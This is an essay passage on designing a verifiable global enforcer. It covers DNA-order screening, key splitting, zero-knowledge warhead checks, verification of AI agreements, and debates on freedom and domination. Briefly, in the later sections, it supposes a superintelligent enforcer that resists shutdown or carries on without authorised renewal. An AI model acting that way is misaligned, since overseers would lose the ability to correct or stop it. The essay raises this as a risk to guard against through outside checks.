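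Companies that make DNA to order show how these requirements might work in practice. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen discusses these companies in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). About 80 percent of DNA made to order comes from members of an industry consortium, who voluntarily compare orders with a list of dangerous pathogens. They keep the orders for at least eight years and do not have to encrypt or ever delete them. The records reveal what customers plan to do, and are an obvious target for thieves.

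Nielsen describes three improvements, some of which the SecureDNA project has already prototyped. The screening service could compare encrypted orders with the list without learning what a customer had ordered, although the company that makes the DNA would still have to know. The company could keep encrypted records that it couldn't routinely read. If a new pathogen appeared, an outside authority could decrypt the records, much as a judge issues a search warrant, to find out who had ordered it. Finally, the list itself could stay secret so that attackers couldn't use it as a catalogue.

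Cryptographers can also split a key among several people. Suppose seven people hold pieces, and any five can together unlock a record. If each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an improper request, and they decide independently, an improper request succeeds about once in 5,700 attempts. If each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a proper one, it succeeds 97 percent of the time. A government that could threaten all seven would remove that independence and defeat the arrangement, since, as Nielsen remarks, someone with a gun can force you to hand over your keys.

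In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the broader goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning a system that could prevent catastrophes and leave people at least as free as they are now. "Provably" stands for very strong guarantees, since nobody can prove mathematically how a system will behave in the real world. He is hopeful partly because most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition, so even obvious improvements remain untried. But he still regards the idea as a last resort. Overseers can become the danger. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people in the United States, were the work of a US Army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation.

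### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors need to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. Most proposals have relied on an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead, compares the result with a known warhead and shows only a green or red light. Because the machine still holds the secret measurements, the inspectors worry that the host country has rigged the light, and the host worries that the inspectors will extract the measurements.

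*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could let Alice convince Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without letting him learn the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair.
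2. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags.

Bob sees only Alice's number added to a random number that he doesn't know. If the bags differ, Alice can fool him only by preparing one pair of buckets with the opposite difference and hoping that he leaves that pair until last. Her chance is one in ten, or one in a million if she has to succeed six times with fresh buckets.

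In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles. They pass through the object and strike a grid of detectors, each of which starts at a secret random value. A detector counts up to 7 and then returns to 0, so one that starts at 5 and receives 4 more shows 1. Every reading is equally likely whatever the object contains, so no amount of intelligence could recover the design from one grid. But an inspector can compare two grids that started with the same values, one exposed to a known warhead and the other to the object under inspection. If the objects differ, the grids will differ too. In computer simulations of a much simplified warhead part, this method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

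In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea on objects made of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles. Before each test, they preloaded every detector with as many bubbles as the genuine object would block, so that a genuine object would bring every total to about 1,200. The genuine object produced a flat picture, apart from random noise. Three altered objects stood out clearly. A fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was less obvious, since noise alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time.

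In a real inspection, the host would prepare the detectors in private and the inspector would decide at random which set to use with which object. Suppose a host presented nine fakes and one real warhead, with detectors prepared to match. If each comparison missed a fake 10 percent of the time, the host would have a 19 percent chance of escaping detection. Four independent rounds would reduce this to about 0.1 percent.

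The table compares what these systems handle.

| System | What it senses | What it stores | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom tag | Nearly everything the wearer does | Encrypted recordings | A live feed, after an alarm |
| Bomb-sniffing dog | Every smell from a suitcase | Nothing | Whether it smells explosives |
| Warhead check with an information barrier | The warhead's design | The design, during the check | A green or red light |
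| Zero-knowledge warhead check | The warhead's effect on neutrons, added to a secret value | Totals that look random | Whether two objects match |

The warhead check protects the host's secrets only if the host follows the rules. If the host presents a fake, the picture is no longer flat and reveals something about the fake's design, which Philippe and colleagues think might deter cheating. An enforcer like this would learn only about violators. But an honest host who prepared the detectors badly would presumably leak secrets too, so a laboratory might leave itself a safety margin, for instance by not submitting its most valuable work for checking.

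None of this is ready for use on real weapons. The 2016 experiment used no nuclear materials, and it examined objects from one direction with neutrons of one energy. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment that hid the object behind a filter of secret composition. Inspectors could learn only the combined mass and composition of the object and filter, which puts an upper limit on what the object contains. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the best protocol as not fully worked out.

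### Beyond warheads

A warhead is easier to check than a laboratory because inspectors can compare it with a genuine one. There is no such reference object for research that does not make a pandemic virus. The founders would have to turn the ban into a test that a computer could run. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the laboratory had passed the test, but not that the test was a good one. The proof also would not help inspectors find undeclared laboratories.

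Some privacy protections, such as differential privacy, can't help find individual plotters. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to a published result that one person's data can hardly affect it. Under one strict setting, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. If an alarm had a one in a million chance of sounding when no plotter was present, a plotter could raise that to only about 1.1 in a million. Health officials can use this method to track an epidemic, but an alarm for plotters has to depend heavily on one person's data.

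The night watchman's duties include preventing rival superintelligences, perhaps by auditing the systems that companies train. Companies guard those systems closely, so agreements on AI need something closer to the warhead check. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips in large training runs save occasional snapshots of the model, which inspectors could check against the developer's training records in a facility that both sides trusted. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways of verifying such agreements, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They thought that states could eventually rely on these methods, but that engineers had yet to build many of the technologies or test them against determined cheats.

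It would be hardest to verify that an enforcer had not kept a copy of the data. A system can prove that it ran the agreed test, but not that it ran nothing else on the same data. The safest design therefore never gives the enforcer the data, as in the warhead check. The freedom tag does give it the data, and Bostrom notes that the authorities wouldn't need to break anyone's encryption because they could watch people type. If an enforcer had to sense everything to prevent a virus attack, people would have to rely on its promise to delete the data.

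### Power held in reserve

Bostrom suggests building intensive surveillance in advance and leaving most of it switched off, because the system would take years to build and a new danger might give only days of warning. He concedes that building it would bring some of the harms of using it. He quotes a warning about a scheme to put cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. According to the warning, officials might respect the rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and worse people might eventually control them.

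An enforcer that stopped nobody because nobody tried anything would be an extreme case of such unused power, but it could still restrict people. *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) describes Jones, who does what Black wants of his own accord while Black stands ready to force him. The paper's argument about responsibility works only if Black has closed off Jones's alternatives, so it assumes that an observer who never acts can still take options away. The story therefore doesn't support the view that such an enforcer restricts no one, though it can seem to.

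John Locke described a closer parallel in the seventeenth century. A man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and he stays willingly, though he isn't free to leave. A backstop enforcer is more like the lock than like Black in Frankfurt's story, because it prevents acts and doesn't make anyone perform them. It therefore avoids Alvarez's objection to that story. *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'* argues that, given what it means to act, nothing could cause a person to perform an action they can't avoid.

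*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains another objection, that Frankfurt's example only moves Jones's alternatives to an earlier moment. Black must be able to tell that Jones is about to decide differently, so Jones can at least give some sign of it. Frankfurt replies that giving such a sign isn't a decision and carries no moral weight. A person under an enforcer that waits for an attempt can do much more than give a sign. They can decide to make a banned virus, recruit help and begin, though they can't finish. An enforcer that stepped in at the first hint of an intention would leave them little more than the sign.

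An idle enforcer therefore restricts everyone, including billions of people who would never want to make a virus. It takes away their ability to do what it forbids, which was its purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether it also makes people less free to do what it permits.

### The kindly master and the gentle giant

Philip Pettit, who in the 1990s revived an idea of liberty that goes back to the Roman republic, thinks that power can reduce freedom even when it is never used. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, but the master could at any moment, and nobody could stop him. Pettit calls this domination and considers it a loss of freedom in its own right. He thinks a law that people control together doesn't dominate them, even though it stops them from doing things.

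On this view, an enforcer with perfect judgement is a better master, but still a master. It may never close a lawful laboratory, just as a master may never raise his voice, but the laboratory stays open because the enforcer chooses to leave it open.

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer disagree. They measure freedom by the combinations of things a person could do without somebody preventing them, and by how likely prevention is. This measure explains much of what is wrong with ordinary masters. If a master lets a slave visit the market, but would lock him up for going there after insulting the master, the slave can't do both. Where there is no chance of interference, however, they see no loss of freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could rule a community by force, but has no wish to and keeps to himself. On their view, his existence hardly reduces his neighbours'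 freedom.

Accuracy directly affects this measure. Suppose a laboratory has 100 lawful projects, each with a 0.3 percent chance of leading to a wrongful closure. The chance of completing all 100 undisturbed is 74 percent. If the risk per project falls to one in 10,000, that chance rises to 99 percent, and with a flawless enforcer it is 100 percent. The measure also depends on what the enforcer wants, because an accurate enforcer could still be oppressive if it recognised every lawful act but blocked some anyway.

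Pettit objects that if freedom depends only on the likelihood of interference, slaves could make themselves freer by flattering their masters. Carter and Kramer can answer that flattery secures only combinations of actions that include flattering. A slave who has to flatter the master before going to the market still can't go there without flattering him, so the slave is no freer than before.

Nobody would gain anything by flattering a flawless enforcer that kept to its list, because it would treat critics and admirers alike. People would therefore have no reason for the fawning that Pettit finds so degrading. Fawning is an important symptom of domination, but Pettit would say that people were still dominated without it.

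Pettit's critics reply that if the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free, because enough of our neighbours could always join together against us. Pettit answers that only agents dominate, and that a crowd that could organise itself isn't yet an agent with a will. That answer may work for neighbours, but it makes the enforcer look worse, because the enforcer is a single agent with plans and the strength to carry them out.

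Designers could make the enforcer less like an agent. A lock has no will, and people don't think a lock dominates them, though whoever holds the key might. An enforcer that mechanically followed a fixed list would be closer to a lock, and whoever could rewrite the list would hold the power. An enforcer that interprets vague duties and resists shutdown is much closer to a master. Pettit would worry about the discretion that helps it handle unforeseen cases.

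Pettit's theory also gives one of the best arguments for having an enforcer. A strong country dominates a small neighbour even in peacetime, because it could invade. The small country's government may avoid lawful and sensible policies, such as a trade deal with a third country, to keep the neighbour content. An enforcer that reliably stopped invasions would end this domination, much as the law protects a worker from a violent employer. The small country would then have an impartial master instead of a self-interested one, which is probably an improvement, but Pettit would want to know who controls the enforcer.

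### Rules that others can check

Under the night-watchman proposal, the major powers would control the enforcer. If each of the five in the earlier example had an independent 20 percent chance every year of supporting an amendment that would harm small countries, all five would agree about once in 3,000 years. For Carter and Kramer, that makes small countries very slightly less free. Pettit would point out that the five could still pass the amendment whenever they agreed, and small countries would have no say.

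Carter and Kramer better explain what people can do under the enforcer, while Pettit better explains why they might resent the arrangement even if it never harmed them. In practice, both views support outside checks on the enforcer. Carter and Kramer have a reason to want them because checks make interference less likely, and a long record of good conduct doesn't show what a superintelligence would do if its aims changed. Pettit would want checks however unlikely interference was, and he would want the people under the enforcer to share control of them.

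The techniques that hide people's data from the enforcer could also help people check the enforcer. The enforcer could use them to prove to each laboratory that it had applied the same test to everyone, without revealing other laboratories' data or the parts of the test that would help an attacker. Trask and colleagues think such tools could let small organisations audit information they can't see. A laboratory in a country that never signed the treaty could then confirm that it had faced the same test as the others. But the proof would cover only the test, so it wouldn't reveal whether the enforcer had closed the laboratory for some other reason.

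Auditors would also need some power of their own. Without it, they could tell the world if they caught the enforcer breaking its rules, but nobody could make it stop. The founders might therefore make the enforcer's authority lapse unless outsiders renewed it, for example by requiring five of seven key-holders from different parts of the world to renew it each month. If each key-holder had a 2 percent chance of failing to renew in any month, independently of the others, the authority would lapse by accident about once in 300 years. Attackers could also cause a lapse by stopping three key-holders, so the key-holders would need protection. The founders would also have to build the renewal requirement into the machines the enforcer uses, because a system strong enough to hold back every army might otherwise carry on without permission.
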